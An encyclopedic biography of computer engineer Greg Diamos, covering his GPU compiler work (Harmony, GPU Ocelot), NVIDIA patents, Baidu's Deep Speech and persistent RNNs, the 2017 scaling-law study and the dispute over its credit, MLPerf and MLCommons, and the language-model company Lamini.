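# Greg Diamos: his career in GPU computing, machine learning benchmarks and language models

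## Who is Greg Diamos, and what did he build at Georgia Tech and NVIDIA?

Gregory (Greg) Diamos is an American computer engineer who works on the software and hardware that run neural networks. He earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech, which published his thesis in 2012, and worked at the chip company NVIDIA. By the end of 2014 he had moved to the Silicon Valley AI Lab (SVAIL) of the Chinese internet company Baidu. He was still leading its computer systems research in October 2018, according to his biography in Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning Seminar Fall 2018* (2018). In 2018 he also helped found MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for machine learning systems, and later MLCommons, the consortium that has run MLPerf since 2020. After Baidu he was engineering tech lead at Landing AI, a start-up that sells visual inspection systems to manufacturers, according to IndustryWeek's *Greg Diamos*. He then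 founded the language model company Lamini with Sharon Zhou, and it launched publicly in 2023. MWC Barcelona's undated speaker biography, *Greg Diamos*, also lists time as a Fellow at the chip maker AMD, and gives his current jobs as distinguished engineer at the software company RelationalAI and architect of ScalarLM, open-source software for training and running language models.

### GPUs, CUDA and PTX

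A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that runs thousands of simple threads, or sequences of instructions, at once. A computer's central processor, the CPU, has a few fast cores that each handle one or two threads. Engineers built GPUs to draw images, but the same design suits any job that splits into many small, similar calculations. Training a neural network means using data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Inference means running the trained network. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time, and GPUs are now the main hardware for them.

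CUDA is NVIDIA's programming system for running general programs on its GPUs. The programmer writes ordinary code for the CPU and puts the heavy arithmetic into kernels. A kernel is a function that the CPU launches on the GPU, where many threads execute it in parallel. A compiler translates kernels into GPU instructions in two stages. The first stage produces PTX, a virtual instruction set that no chip executes directly. The second translates the PTX for the particular NVIDIA GPU in the machine, normally just before the program runs. NVIDIA can therefore change its chips' real instructions between generations without breaking old programs.

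PTX also defines how threads are grouped, and much of Diamos's early work depends on this grouping. *Translating GPU Binaries to Tiered SIMD Architectures with Ocelot* (Diamos, Kerr and Kesavan, 2009) describes it for compiler writers. The hardware runs threads in small groups called warps, whose members execute the same instruction together. Warps make up a block, which at the time could hold up to 512 threads. Threads in a block can share a small, fast memory and can wait at a barrier until all of them have reached it. Blocks make up the kernel and may run in any order, or all at once, with no barrier between them. The lack of a barrier between blocks lets the same kernel run on a chip with two processing units or two hundred, though it can seem restrictive to a programmer.

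### Harmony

When Diamos began his research, CUDA programs ran only on NVIDIA chips. On a machine with several processors, the programmer also had to find out how many GPUs it contained and of what type, then assign work to each by hand. A program written for one GPU did not benefit from a second, and a program that divided work between a fast GPU and a slow one could be badly balanced on newer hardware.

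His answer was Harmony, which he worked on with his supervisor, Sudhakar Yalamanchili. Yalamanchili came to Georgia Tech from Honeywell's research laboratories in 1989 and taught there until his death in 2019, according to *Sudhakar Yalamanchili*, an obituary from the computer architecture conference MICRO. Diamos and Yalamanchili first presented the idea in *Harmony* (2008), a four-page conference paper. It became the subject of Diamos's thesis, *Harmony: an execution model for heterogeneous systems* (2012). Heterogeneous systems are machines that contain different kinds of processors.

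*Speculative Execution on Multi-GPU Systems* (Diamos and Yalamanchili, 2010) gives the fullest description of Harmony as a working system. Harmony treats each kernel as a single large instruction and leaves its internals alone, since CUDA already handles the thousands of threads on one GPU well. Each kernel declares the variables it reads and writes. As the program runs, supporting software called the runtime goes through the kernels in the order the programmer wrote them and builds a graph of their dependencies.

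Suppose kernel A reads *x* and writes *y*, kernel B reads *z* and writes *w*, and kernel C adds *y* to *w*. A and B share no variables, so the runtime can run one on a GPU and the other on a CPU core at the same time. C has to wait for both. To assign kernels to processors, the runtime predicts how long each kernel would take on each type of processor (the average error was 6.53%) and looks for the assignment that finishes soonest. It can also remove conflicts that arise only because two kernels use the same variable name. If B needs to overwrite a variable that A is still reading, the runtime gives B a separate copy to write to, so both can run at once. This uses some extra memory.

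The programmer writes a plain sequence of steps, and the runtime runs them in parallel where it can. Loops and if-statements limit this parallelism, because the runtime cannot determine which kernels come next until the condition has been evaluated. The programs that Diamos and Yalamanchili studied had on average only 5.78 kernels between one such decision and the next, and some of those depended on each other, so there was too little parallel work to keep ten processors busy.

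So the 2010 version guesses. It predicts the outcome of each decision from past outcomes, as CPUs do for single instructions, and launches kernels from the predicted path early. It keeps the last certain copy of every variable and goes back to it if the guess was wrong. A guess costs something when it fails, and the runtime weighs this with a simple formula:

expected benefit = P × (T_E + T_M) − (1 − P) × T_R

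P is the probability that the prediction is right, T_E is the computing time saved, T_M is the time saved on copying memory, and T_R is the time wasted on a kernel that should not have run. If a prediction has a 95% chance of being right, and would save 10 milliseconds if right and waste 10 if wrong, the expected gain is 9 milliseconds, so the runtime runs the kernel.

Diamos and Yalamanchili tried this on a machine with four CPU cores and six GPUs of two types. Without guessing, Harmony ran the test programs an average of 14.8 times faster than a single CPU core, and matrix multiplication 57.6 times faster. Guessing gave a further average speedup of 3.98 times for the programs their model had predicted would benefit. Matrix multiplication gained nothing more because it already had enough independent kernels. One program, which encrypted files, became slower when it could use the whole machine.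 Its GPU version was at least ten times slower than its CPU version, so even one kernel sent to the wrong processor slowed the program down. They attributed this to their own inefficient GPU code.

These numbers have a major limitation. Diamos and Yalamanchili wrote the Harmony test programs themselves and converted them to Harmony's form by hand, because no compiler for it existed, and the prototype could not yet run ordinary CUDA programs. The measurements show that the scheduling works once somebody has declared every kernel's inputs and outputs, but they don't show whether existing software could ever be converted to that form with little effort.

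### GPU Ocelot

A scheduler that chooses between a CPU and a GPU needs a version of each kernel for both. In his thesis proposal, *An Execution Model and Runtime For Heterogeneous Many-Core Systems*, Diamos (2011) joined Harmony to GPU Ocelot, a dynamic compiler that ran the same PTX on either kind of processor, so that programmers wouldn't have to write each kernel twice. A dynamic compiler translates code while the program runs, so it can adapt to the available hardware. GPU Ocelot became far better known than Harmony.

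Diamos led the development, which started in 2008. He worked most closely with Andrew Kerr, also in the Georgia Tech group, who later wrote his 2013 thesis on dynamic compilation. Naila Farooqui, who worked with Diamos again on ScalarLM, also contributed. The first design, in the 2009 report by Diamos, Kerr and Mukil Kesavan, used IBM's Cell processor as its example. The version people came to use translated PTX for x86 CPUs, the kind in most PCs and servers. Diamos, Kerr, Yalamanchili and Nathan Clark gave an overview of it in a 2010 paper.

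Ocelot replaces the library through which a CUDA program talks to the GPU. The program itself stays as it is, with no need for the source code. When it launches a kernel, the following happens:

1. Ocelot parses the kernel's PTX and builds a graph of its possible paths and of the flow of data between instructions.
2. It transforms the PTX. Many of the changes deal with features that a CPU lacks, above all the hundreds of threads in a block.
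3. It translates the result into the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler toolkit. Where PTX has a single instruction for a sine or an exponential and the CPU has none, Ocelot substitutes a call to a software function.
4. LLVM optimises the code and generates x86 instructions.
5. Ocelot's runtime starts worker threads on the CPU cores and hands them blocks to execute until none remain.

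Leaving the last stages to LLVM saved a great deal of work, because LLVM could already produce code for many chips.

A CPU core cannot hold 256 threads at once, and switching between them in software is slow. The natural solution is to turn the threads into a loop that does the work of thread 0, then thread 1, and so on up to 255. However, a single loop can give the wrong answer if the kernel contains a barrier, where each thread waits for the others. For example, a kernel might reverse a list of 256 numbers by having each thread *i* copy number *i* into shared memory, wait at a barrier, and then fetch the number at position 255 − *i*. In a single loop, thread 0 would try to fetch the last number before thread 255 had copied it.

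Ocelot therefore cuts the kernel at the barrier and puts a loop around each half:

```
for i = 0 to 255:   shared[i] = input[i]
for i = 0 to 255:   output[i] = shared[255 - i]
```

The first loop finishes before the second starts, which is all the barrier requires, so one core can do the work of 256 threads without switching between them. If a thread computes a value before the barrier and needs it afterwards, the value has to be saved in memory, because the core has only one set of registers (the small stores that hold the numbers in use). Diamos and colleagues called the technique thread compression, though it was later called thread fusion. They credited the idea to earlier work by John Stratton and others, who had applied it to CUDA source code. Ocelot extended it to compiled PTX at run time.

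Branches raise a similar difficulty because threads in a warp run in lockstep, and a branch can send them different ways. NVIDIA's chips handle this divergence in hardware. For processors that don't, Diamos and colleagues proposed a check after each branch that might split the warp. If all threads take the same path, they continue together. Otherwise, the runtime splits the warp into two partly filled warps and reunites them at the next barrier.

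Diamos's 2009 report on the x86 translator, *The Design and Implementation Ocelot's Dynamic Binary Translator from PTX to Multi-Core*, lists over 100 applications on which he had validated it, drawn from NVIDIA's samples and university benchmark collections. By the 2010 paper, the number had passed 130. This is good evidence that the translation was correct on real programs, but the 2010 paper also found a conflict affecting speed that no translator removes by itself.

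A kernel carefully tuned for NVIDIA hardware may run correctly on a CPU but use its memory poorly, because the order in which threads should read memory differs between the two. When 256 threads add up a long array on a GPU, neighbouring threads should read neighbouring elements: thread 0 takes element 0, thread 1 takes element 1, and on the next step each jumps 256 places ahead. The hardware can then fetch the data for a whole warp in a few wide transfers. A CPU core that runs the threads one after another would jump through the array 256 elements at a time and use only one number from each stretch of memory it fetched. The CPU does best when each thread reads one continuous piece of the array, which is a bad arrangement for the GPU.

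Ocelot also had uses beyond running CUDA on a CPU. It included an emulator that executed PTX one instruction at a time, with tools to catch faulty memory accesses and record what a program did. Diamos and Yalamanchili used it to log every memory access in seven CUDA programs and work out how much faster each could run, at most, with unlimited processors. A simulation with 112 kernels could run about 111 times faster, while an astronomy program with a single kernel could not run any faster. Georgia Tech's tribute to Yalamanchili described Ocelot as widely used in industry and academia for computer architecture research.

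Its best-known industrial use is harder to confirm. According to the revived project's page, GPU Ocelot, Ocelot became part of OptiX, NVIDIA's software for ray tracing (rendering images by following rays of light), as the fallback for machines that had to use the CPU. NVIDIA engineers Parker, Friedrich and colleagues (2013) wrote in *GPU Ray Tracing* that OptiX had a CPU fallback that worked by translating PTX, but they did not name Ocelot. Three of them, David Luebke, James Bigler and Greg Humphreys, appear in the list of names that accompanies Ocelot's code. The claim is plausible, but its source is the project itself.

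The original team eventually stopped maintaining the code. In 2023 other developers updated it to work with a recent version of LLVM, and it passed the original suite of 32 test programs. The developers of tinygrad, a small open-source framework for neural networks, keep a copy of this revived code. Some accounts also credit them with the revival, but the project's page does not mention tinygrad.

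### NVIDIA

Before NVIDIA employed Diamos, it helped fund the Harmony research with grants, fellowships and equipment. He worked there as a research scientist and later as an architect for CUDA software and for the streaming multiprocessor, the unit of a GPU that executes blocks of threads. The MWC Barcelona biography mentions only the CUDA post, without dates. His 2011 thesis proposal and his first Baidu paper, from December 2014, are roughly three years apart, so he probably worked at NVIDIA for no longer than that.

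The 2018 Georgia Tech biography credits him with contributions to "compiler and microarchitecture technologies used in the Volta GPU", the most important claim about his work in this period. NVIDIA released Volta in 2017, about three years after he left, so his contributions must have been to the early design.

His patents give some idea of what that part was. Patent Leaderboard's *Gregory Diamos* lists six from NVIDIA, granted between December 2015 and September 2018. He is the only inventor on one, which covers translating and optimising "bulk synchronous" programs, the kind Ocelot handled, in which barriers separate stretches of parallel work. Three more, all with Mojtaba Mehrara, cover grouping instructions, scheduling regions of code and allocating registers. He worked with register files again at Baidu, on persistent RNNs, a way of keeping a neural network's weights on the chip.

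The other two concern divergence, the problem that had made Ocelot's software check necessary. On older NVIDIA chips, a warp had one shared position in the program. At a branch, the hardware ran the threads on one side while the rest waited, then ran the other side. If a thread on the first side needed something from a thread on the second, the program hung. A convergence barrier, the subject of the patent granted in 2018, avoids this. The chip records which threads should rejoin after the branch and holds the early arrivals at that point until the rest arrive. In the meantime, the scheduler can switch between the two sides.

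Volta was the first NVIDIA generation to give each thread its own position in the program, so it needs a mechanism like the convergence barrier to bring the threads back together. The patent closely fits the biography's account of Volta, but the link between them is an inference. Patent Leaderboard lists eight other inventors on the convergence barrier, including Olivier Giroux, Diamos's co-inventor on the other divergence patent. Neither the patent list nor the biographies show how much of the design was his.

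## What did he do at Baidu, and what was his part in the scaling finding?

Baidu runs China's largest search engine. In 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher from Stanford, and gave him $100 million to research and deploy AI, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Ng's team worked at SVAIL, a lab in Sunnyvale, California. MWC Barcelona describes Diamos as a founding engineer of the lab, and he was there by the autumn of 2014, when he helped recruit Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had a background in biology, and the team did not know what to make of him. Diamos read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Amodei joined that November.

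Adam Coates directed the lab, and Bryan Catanzaro, like Diamos, had come from NVIDIA. Sharan Narang, Joel Hestness and Jesse Engel, a materials scientist, worked on the lab's studies of scale. Big Technology reports that turf battles and interference from China eventually drove many researchers away. Diamos stayed longer than most of the early team and was still there when he helped start MLPerf.

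### Deep Speech

The lab began with speech recognition. Older systems passed a recording through a chain of separately designed parts, such as a dictionary of phonemes and a model of how each one sounds. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) replaced most of the chain with one recurrent neural network (RNN), which works through a sequence step by step and carries information forward as it goes. It took in short slices of sound and gave a probability for each letter. A separate language model then corrected the spelling, for example turning "bostin" into "boston". The system got 16.0% of words wrong on a standard test of telephone conversations, the best published result at the time. Diamos was one of the paper's 11 authors.

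Training it was slow, and a recurrent network is hard to speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. The team first used data parallelism, in which each GPU processed a different batch of recordings and worked out a gradient, the set of changes to the weights that would reduce the error on that batch. The GPUs then combined their gradients and all made the same update. This worked well on two or four GPUs. With more, the combined batch became so large that adding recordings to it no longer made the network learn faster.

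So they also split the network itself by time. Its recurrent layer read each recording in both directions. One GPU took the first half of the recording and read forwards from the beginning, while the other took the second half and read backwards from the end. When both reached the middle, they exchanged results and swapped directions. This kept both GPUs busy, and the recurrent layer needed only one exchange of data between them.

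*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) dropped this split and relied on data parallelism, normally with 8 or 16 GPUs and 64 recordings on each. The GPUs had to add up their gradients after every batch, an operation called all-reduce, so its speed mattered. The team wrote its own version of a known method in which the GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient to their neighbours. On 8 GPUs, this version cut the all-reduce time for one pass through the English data from about 13.6 hours with the standard software to 41 minutes. On 128 GPUs, the speedup was smaller, at 3.8 times. A full training run on 8 or 16 GPUs became 2.5 times faster.

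The system sustained about 50 teraflops (50 trillion calculations a second) on 16 GPUs, around half the hardware's theoretical peak. Training that would have taken three to six weeks on one GPU took three to five days. This let the researchers try more designs, which they credited for much of the improvement in accuracy. Deep Speech 2 made fewer errors than paid human transcribers on three of four tests of people reading aloud, but more on noisy speech and most accents.

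The paper lists its 34 authors alphabetically, so it doesn't show how much of the training system was Diamos's work. According to MWC Barcelona's biography, he co-invented, and wrote the software for, the first cluster to train networks on 1,000 GPUs, and trained the first speech and language model based on deep learning to reach "billions of users". The largest runs in the lab's speech papers used 128 GPUs, though a cluster of 1,000 could have run many jobs at once. The claim that the cluster was the first rests on the biography. The number of users looks too high for Baidu alone, since its main market has about 1.4 billion people. In a talk on his next project, Diamos (2016) said the lab's goal was technology that would affect 100 million people.

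### Persistent RNNs

That project is the Baidu paper on which Diamos is first author, and the one closest to his earlier work on GPUs. Diamos, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent RNNs*, set out to make recurrent networks run fast on small batches. A simple recurrent layer calculates:

h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the layer's output, W and U are matrices of weights, b is another set of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The GPU can calculate W x_t for every step at once, but it has to calculate U h_(t−1) one step at a time. Normally each step was a separate kernel. A kernel loses the contents of its registers when it ends, so the GPU had to fetch all of U from main memory again at every step. With 64 recordings in a batch, it used each fetched weight 64 times, so it spent less time fetching weights per recording. With four recordings,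 it spent most of its time waiting for memory.

Diamos and colleagues solved this by running one kernel for the whole sequence and keeping U in the registers throughout. This is possible because a GPU has so many threads that their registers together hold more than its caches do. On NVIDIA's Titan X, the team set aside 896 bytes of registers in each of 6,144 threads, or about 5.5 megabytes in total. That is just enough for a layer with 1,152 units, whose 1,152 × 1,152 recurrent weights take up about 5.3 megabytes.

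Each of the chip's 24 multiprocessors held 48 rows of the matrix and produced 48 of the 1,152 outputs. Before the next step, every multiprocessor needed the outputs of all the others. CUDA had no barrier between blocks, as Diamos had explained in his Ocelot work. Programmers usually got the same effect by ending one kernel and launching another, but that would have emptied the registers. The team instead wrote its own barrier in low-level code, which had about a tenth of the delay of a new launch.

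At a batch size of four, the speed rose from 0.099 to 2.8 teraflops, which the paper rounds to a 30-fold gain. This is the most favourable comparison. With batches of 64, the ordinary method reached about 1.5 teraflops at the same layer size, so the gain was less than twofold.

Small batches saved memory and let the team use more GPUs. To train on a batch of 64 thirty-second recordings, a GPU had to store 1.3 gigabytes of intermediate results for each layer of 1,760 units, which limited networks to about nine layers. Cutting the batch to four recordings reduced this memory by a factor of 16. The team kept the total batch across all GPUs at 512 recordings, so with 128 GPUs, each had only four. The ordinary method scaled well to 16 GPUs and then fell behind, while the persistent version reached 250 teraflops on 128.

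The benefit to speech recognition was less clear. The team could now train networks with 48 recurrent layers, but it tested them on only 500 hours of audio, and the best network had an error rate of 27.44%. A referee for ICML, the conference that published the paper, found the design interesting but the experimental results confusing.

Diamos and colleagues also modelled how the method would run on future chips, and predicted that 16-bit arithmetic would help more than extra registers or processors. The next year Diamos co-wrote *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), a paper by Baidu and NVIDIA researchers on training networks mostly with 16-bit numbers, which roughly halves the memory needed. Mixed precision training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so that small updates are not lost to rounding, and multiplies the error signal by a large constant so that small gradients do not become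 zero. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still teaches this method, although the newer bfloat16 number format makes the multiplication unnecessary.

### How error falls as data grows

The scaling work grew out of Deep Speech 2. In a 2024 Nutanix podcast interview, *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, Diamos recalled that Engel had repeatedly trained the speech system with different settings. One of the resulting plots seemed to show a regular relationship between the system's accuracy, the size of the network and the amount of data.

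The Deep Speech 2 paper, which lists Engel as an author, supports this part of the account. Amodei and colleagues trained the same network on different amounts of speech. It got 29.23% of words wrong after training on 120 hours, 13.80% after 1,200 and 8.46% after 12,000. They described this as a power law, with error falling by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. Only the second increase matches that figure, as the first cut error by 53%.

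Diamos then took over a group of about 40 researchers, by his account, and had them study this relationship. They spent about a year trying to reproduce it and "absolutely could not break it". The resulting paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), appeared in December 2017, though he dated it to 2016 in the same interview. It has nine authors, and it is unclear how many of the 40 took part. The work used roughly 50 years of GPU time, equivalent to about 50 GPUs running constantly for a year, so his description of the effort is plausible.

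They tested machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each, they shuffled a large data set and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, starting at around a thousandth of the whole. They searched for the size of network that did best on each subset, and scored all of these networks on the same held-out examples. The error followed the formula:

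ε(m) = α m^β

Here ε is the error on new examples, m is the amount of training data, α depends on the problem and the network, and β is a negative exponent that sets how quickly error falls. The equation has two parameters, α and β, though Diamos described it in the interview as having one. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^β, which is the figure in the last column of this table.

| Task | Measure of error | β | Fall when data double |
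|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 4.5% |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 6.3% |
| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8.5% |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 18.7% |
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 19.3% |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | −0.350 | 21.5% |

Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. If it starts at 4.00, doubling the data brings it down to 3.82 for next-word prediction and 3.14 for images. Halving it would take about seven times as much data for images, but about 36,000 times as much for words. Error fell faster still when an image network got five guesses at each picture, dropping by 29% with each doubling of the data (an exponent of −0.488). Hestness and colleagues left this result out of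 their summary table.

Changing the design of the network hardly affected the exponent. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent on next-word prediction, and two speech recognisers also had almost the same exponent as each other. A better design lowered the error by about the same percentage at every amount of data. The best size of network also grew predictably, but more slowly than the data. For the main word models, the best network was about 1.6 times as large when the data doubled.

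The formula holds only over a middle range. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. With enough data, error should level off at a minimum set by mislabelled examples and real ambiguity, but Hestness and colleagues saw this levelling off only in toy problems.

The largest runs are the weakest part of the team's evidence. On the biggest subsets, errors tended to be higher than predicted. The team blamed poor tuning and GPUs that had run out of memory, and more tuning did close much of the gap for the word models. But they treated a departure from the predicted line as a reason to search for better settings, which tends to bring results back towards the line. They also had no theory to predict the exponents. Diamos said in 2024 that he had since come to understand why the relationship holds, and that a theoretical explanation exists.

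The paper also discusses implications for hardware design, the part closest to Diamos's own field. If error falls predictably with more data and larger networks, a chip designer can estimate how much a faster chip will improve accuracy. Even less precise arithmetic that reduces accuracy may be worthwhile, if the extra speed allows a larger network and more data to make up the loss.

### Who discovered scaling laws?

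By Diamos's own account, Engel made the first plot, and Diamos saw that it mattered and put his group to work on it. Hestness is the first author of the 2017 paper, and Diamos is the fourth of nine. MWC Barcelona's biography of Diamos is right that the paper came two years before OpenAI's, but its claim that he "discovered Scaling Laws" is too strong.

The power law itself was not new either. Hestness and colleagues cite theoretical work from the early 1990s by Shun-ichi Amari and others that predicted power laws with exponents of −0.5, −1 or −2. They also cite a 2001 experiment in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained language software on parts of a billion-word collection, with results that appear to follow a power law. Hestness and colleagues added breadth by showing the same pattern in four fields. They also found that real exponents were much smaller than theory had predicted, and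 measured how network size should grow with data. They claimed to be the first to do this across many applications, which is a more modest claim than the biography's and better supported.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They studied only language models but over a much wider range, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, compared with two or three for the Baidu subsets. They fitted separate power laws for model size, data and computation, and used them to work out how large a model should be, and how much data to train it on, with a fixed computing budget. The Baidu paper had left that practical question open. They recommended training very large models on relatively little data and stopping early. In 2022, DeepMind researchers revised this in favour of smaller models and more data, but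 they still fitted curves to decide how to divide the budget. By the time of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI could accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Researchers now often cite the Baidu and OpenAI papers together as the start of work on scaling laws for deep learning. Amodei worked at Baidu and co-wrote the OpenAI paper. Diamos said in the Nutanix interview that Amodei had "really got it", taken the idea with him and put it into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

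Amodei confirms some of this. He told Big Technology that the speech work had a big impact on him "because I saw these very smooth trends". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he recalled noticing at Baidu that the models improved as he made them larger and gave them more data. But he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", and thought the effect might be peculiar to speech. He said early results from GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, persuaded him that language was the place to scale up. In a16z's *Improving AI*, he said GPT-2 gave him confidence. An article reposted as Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* described a renewed argument over who found them first and quoted the Fridman interview.

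Amodei left Baidu for Google and had joined OpenAI by the end of 2016, a year before the Hestness paper came out. When he left, he could have known the Deep Speech 2 results and the plots behind them, but he could have read the finished study only as an outsider. He told Fridman that the early 2020 paper "first showed it for language", without mentioning that his former colleagues had published power laws for word and character models in 2017.

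## What part did he play in founding MLPerf, MLCommons and Lamini?

By 2018, Google, Microsoft and many start-ups were designing their own chips for training and running neural networks. These chips were hard to compare fairly because the field had no consistent benchmarks, as the Google engineer Cliff Young (2018) wrote in *MLPerf*, a talk abstract.

### MLPerf

Existing benchmarks mostly measured speed alone. Baidu's DeepBench timed single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Others, such as Fathom, measured how many examples per second a machine processed when running a whole network. Both kinds could mislead, because a change that speeds up each training step can also make the network learn less in that step.

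*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes two common cases. One is less precise arithmetic, which Diamos had worked on in *Mixed Precision Training*. Lower precision makes each calculation faster, but the loss of accuracy may appear only after tens of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and with some number formats the network never matches the accuracy it would reach with more precise arithmetic. The other is a larger batch, which keeps more chips busy. ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images, needed about 64 epochs to reach 74.9% accuracy with batches of about 4,000 images. With batches of about 16,000, it could need more than 80 epochs, or roughly 30% more computation.

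MLPerf measures how long a system takes to train a network to a fixed quality. Suppose system A takes 0.10 seconds per step and needs 50,000 steps to reach the target accuracy, while system B takes 0.08 seconds per step and needs 70,000. A reaches the target in 83 minutes and B in 93, so A gets the better MLPerf result even though B completes 25% more steps per second.

This rule came from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that ranked entries by training time. DAWNBench let entrants change almost anything, including the network, so a good result might come more from a clever algorithm than from the hardware. MLPerf therefore has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains a mathematically equivalent network and may adjust only a short list of settings. In the open division, entrants can change the network but must use the same data and quality measure.

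Training time also varies by chance because a network starts from random weights. MLPerf requires five runs for vision tasks and ten for others, drops the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest. Mattson and colleagues chose these numbers so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5% for vision and 10% for other tasks. A lead of a few per cent may therefore be due to chance.

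MLPerf brought together people who had built the earlier benchmarks. Engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley began meeting in February 2018, according to MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles*. In Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020), the company's Peter Mattson and two colleagues recalled that "everyone had doubts" about creating an industry standard.

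Diamos was one of six people who presented MLPerf at an O'Reilly conference in New York on 2 May 2018, according to the programme. The others were Mattson, Young, the Berkeley computer architect David Patterson, Peter Bailis of Stanford and Gu-Yeon Wei of Harvard. Patterson wrote that he thought this was MLPerf's first public event, in an email thread that Kanter began (2023, *History*). In the same thread, Paulius Micikevicius of NVIDIA recalled that a small group from Baidu, Google, Stanford and perhaps Harvard had drafted the first benchmarks and some starter code before NVIDIA joined later in May.

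Diamos was part of that small group. *A Benchmark for Machine Learning from an Academic/Industry Cooperative* (Goyal, Narang and colleagues, 2018) lists three contributors from Baidu, Siddharth Goyal, Sharan Narang and Diamos. Its draft suite of seven tasks included speech recognition with Deep Speech 2 and sentiment analysis with reference code in PaddlePaddle, Baidu's software framework. Neither task was kept in the suite used for the first published results, which came from Google, Intel and NVIDIA in December 2018.

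Diamos is also among the first eight names on the MLPerf paper's long author list. Mattson comes first, the other seven follow in alphabetical order, and the remaining authors are then listed in a separate alphabetical sequence. This suggests that Diamos had a leading role, but it doesn't show which rules or benchmarks he worked on.

The second round came six months after the first and used the same hardware. The best results for systems with 16 chips were on average 1.3 times faster, even though some quality targets had risen. Mattson and colleagues attributed part of the gain to rule changes, but believed that much of it came from better software that ordinary users would also receive.

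### MLCommons

By December 2020, MLPerf had collected more than 2,000 results, and the fastest time for training ResNet had improved more than 13-fold. That month its organisers launched MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that took over MLPerf and set out to build public data sets and shared engineering tools.

Several people and companies claim to have founded MLPerf, MLCommons or both. An older MLCommons page, *Leadership*, describes Mattson as the founder of both and David Kanter as a founder of MLCommons. Google says it co-founded both. Janapa Reddi, a Harvard professor and a vice president at MLCommons, says in *Curriculum Vitae* that he co-founded MLCommons. According to a press release from the chip maker Kalray (2020), Janapa Reddi sat on the founding board with representatives of Alibaba, Facebook AI, Google, Intel and NVIDIA. Diamos appears in neither the leadership page nor the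 press release's account of the board.

MWC Barcelona's biography of Diamos calls him "a founder of MLPerf", and the events of 2018 support this. His claim to have helped found MLCommons rests mainly on the People's Speech, one of its first projects, which began in January 2020, before the consortium existed. *The People's Speech*, by Galvez, Diamos and colleagues, describes a free collection of 31,400 hours of transcribed English speech, licensed for commercial use. That is more than twice as much speech as Baidu's largest Deep Speech 2 experiment used. Diamos, Andrew Ng, Mattson, Kanter and many others also co-wrote a 2023 paper on DataPerf, a set of benchmarks for improving training data.

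MLCommons has since widened what it measures, setting up a working group in November 2023 to develop a standard benchmark for AI safety. In a more recent discussion of MLPerf Endpoints v0.7 with theCUBE, a technology video channel, Kanter described a shift from measuring hardware towards measuring software in real applications.

### From Landing AI to Lamini

Diamos left Baidu for Landing AI, Ng's start-up, between October 2018 and October 2019. His team there developed systems to detect leaks, tiny particles and surface defects, according to IndustryWeek.

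Diamos founded Lamini in 2022 with Sharon Zhou, whose Stanford doctorate Ng had supervised. Ng may have brought them together, but this is only a guess based on their careers. Zhou had been a product manager at Google and two start-ups, and had taught at Stanford. She became Lamini's chief executive, and Diamos became its chief technology officer and worked on its GPU systems. The company's official name was PowerML, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2024).

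Lamini sold software that companies could use to fine-tune open language models, such as Meta's Llama 2, on their private data. When it launched in April 2023, Lamini promised that developers could train a model with a few lines of code. Customers could also run the software in their own data centres, without an internet connection.

Keeping a separate copy of a large model in memory for every customer is expensive, since a model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Lamini used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In an October 2023 technical account, Lamini gave the example of a 30-megabyte adapter for a model of this size. Ten thousand such adapters take up about 300 gigabytes, so they fit alongside one copy of the model in a server with 512 gigabytes of GPU memory. The server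 could switch between customers' models in about three microseconds by changing a few pointers.

### AMD and "software parity"

Lamini ran its models on AMD's GPUs when most of the industry used NVIDIA's. The October 2023 account describes how this began. Its author is evidently Diamos, since he refers to "my Baidu SVAIL team". ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs, was difficult to get working at first. A professor in Britain supplied engineering samples of an AMD chip, and Lamini had one reliable system by December 2022. AMD then donated two servers, which Lamini kept in a converted janitor's closet with extra ventilation and soundproofing. Lamini later moved into a commercial data centre and expanded to 128 GPUs.

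Lamini revealed the arrangement on 26 September 2023. It said it had been running on more than 100 AMD GPUs "in production all year, even before ChatGPT launched". The claim about ChatGPT conflicts with Diamos's account, which dates the first system to a month after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

The announcement also quoted Diamos: "Using Lamini software, ROCm has achieved software parity with CUDA for LLMs." Part of AMD's approach was to imitate CUDA through its HIP system, which has a matching function for each common CUDA function. For example, *cudaMalloc*, which reserves GPU memory, becomes *hipMalloc*. Developers can then convert a large program such as PyTorch, the main framework for training neural networks, mostly by replacing names. GPU Ocelot had moved CUDA programs to other processors by translating their compiled code, whereas HIP changes the source code.

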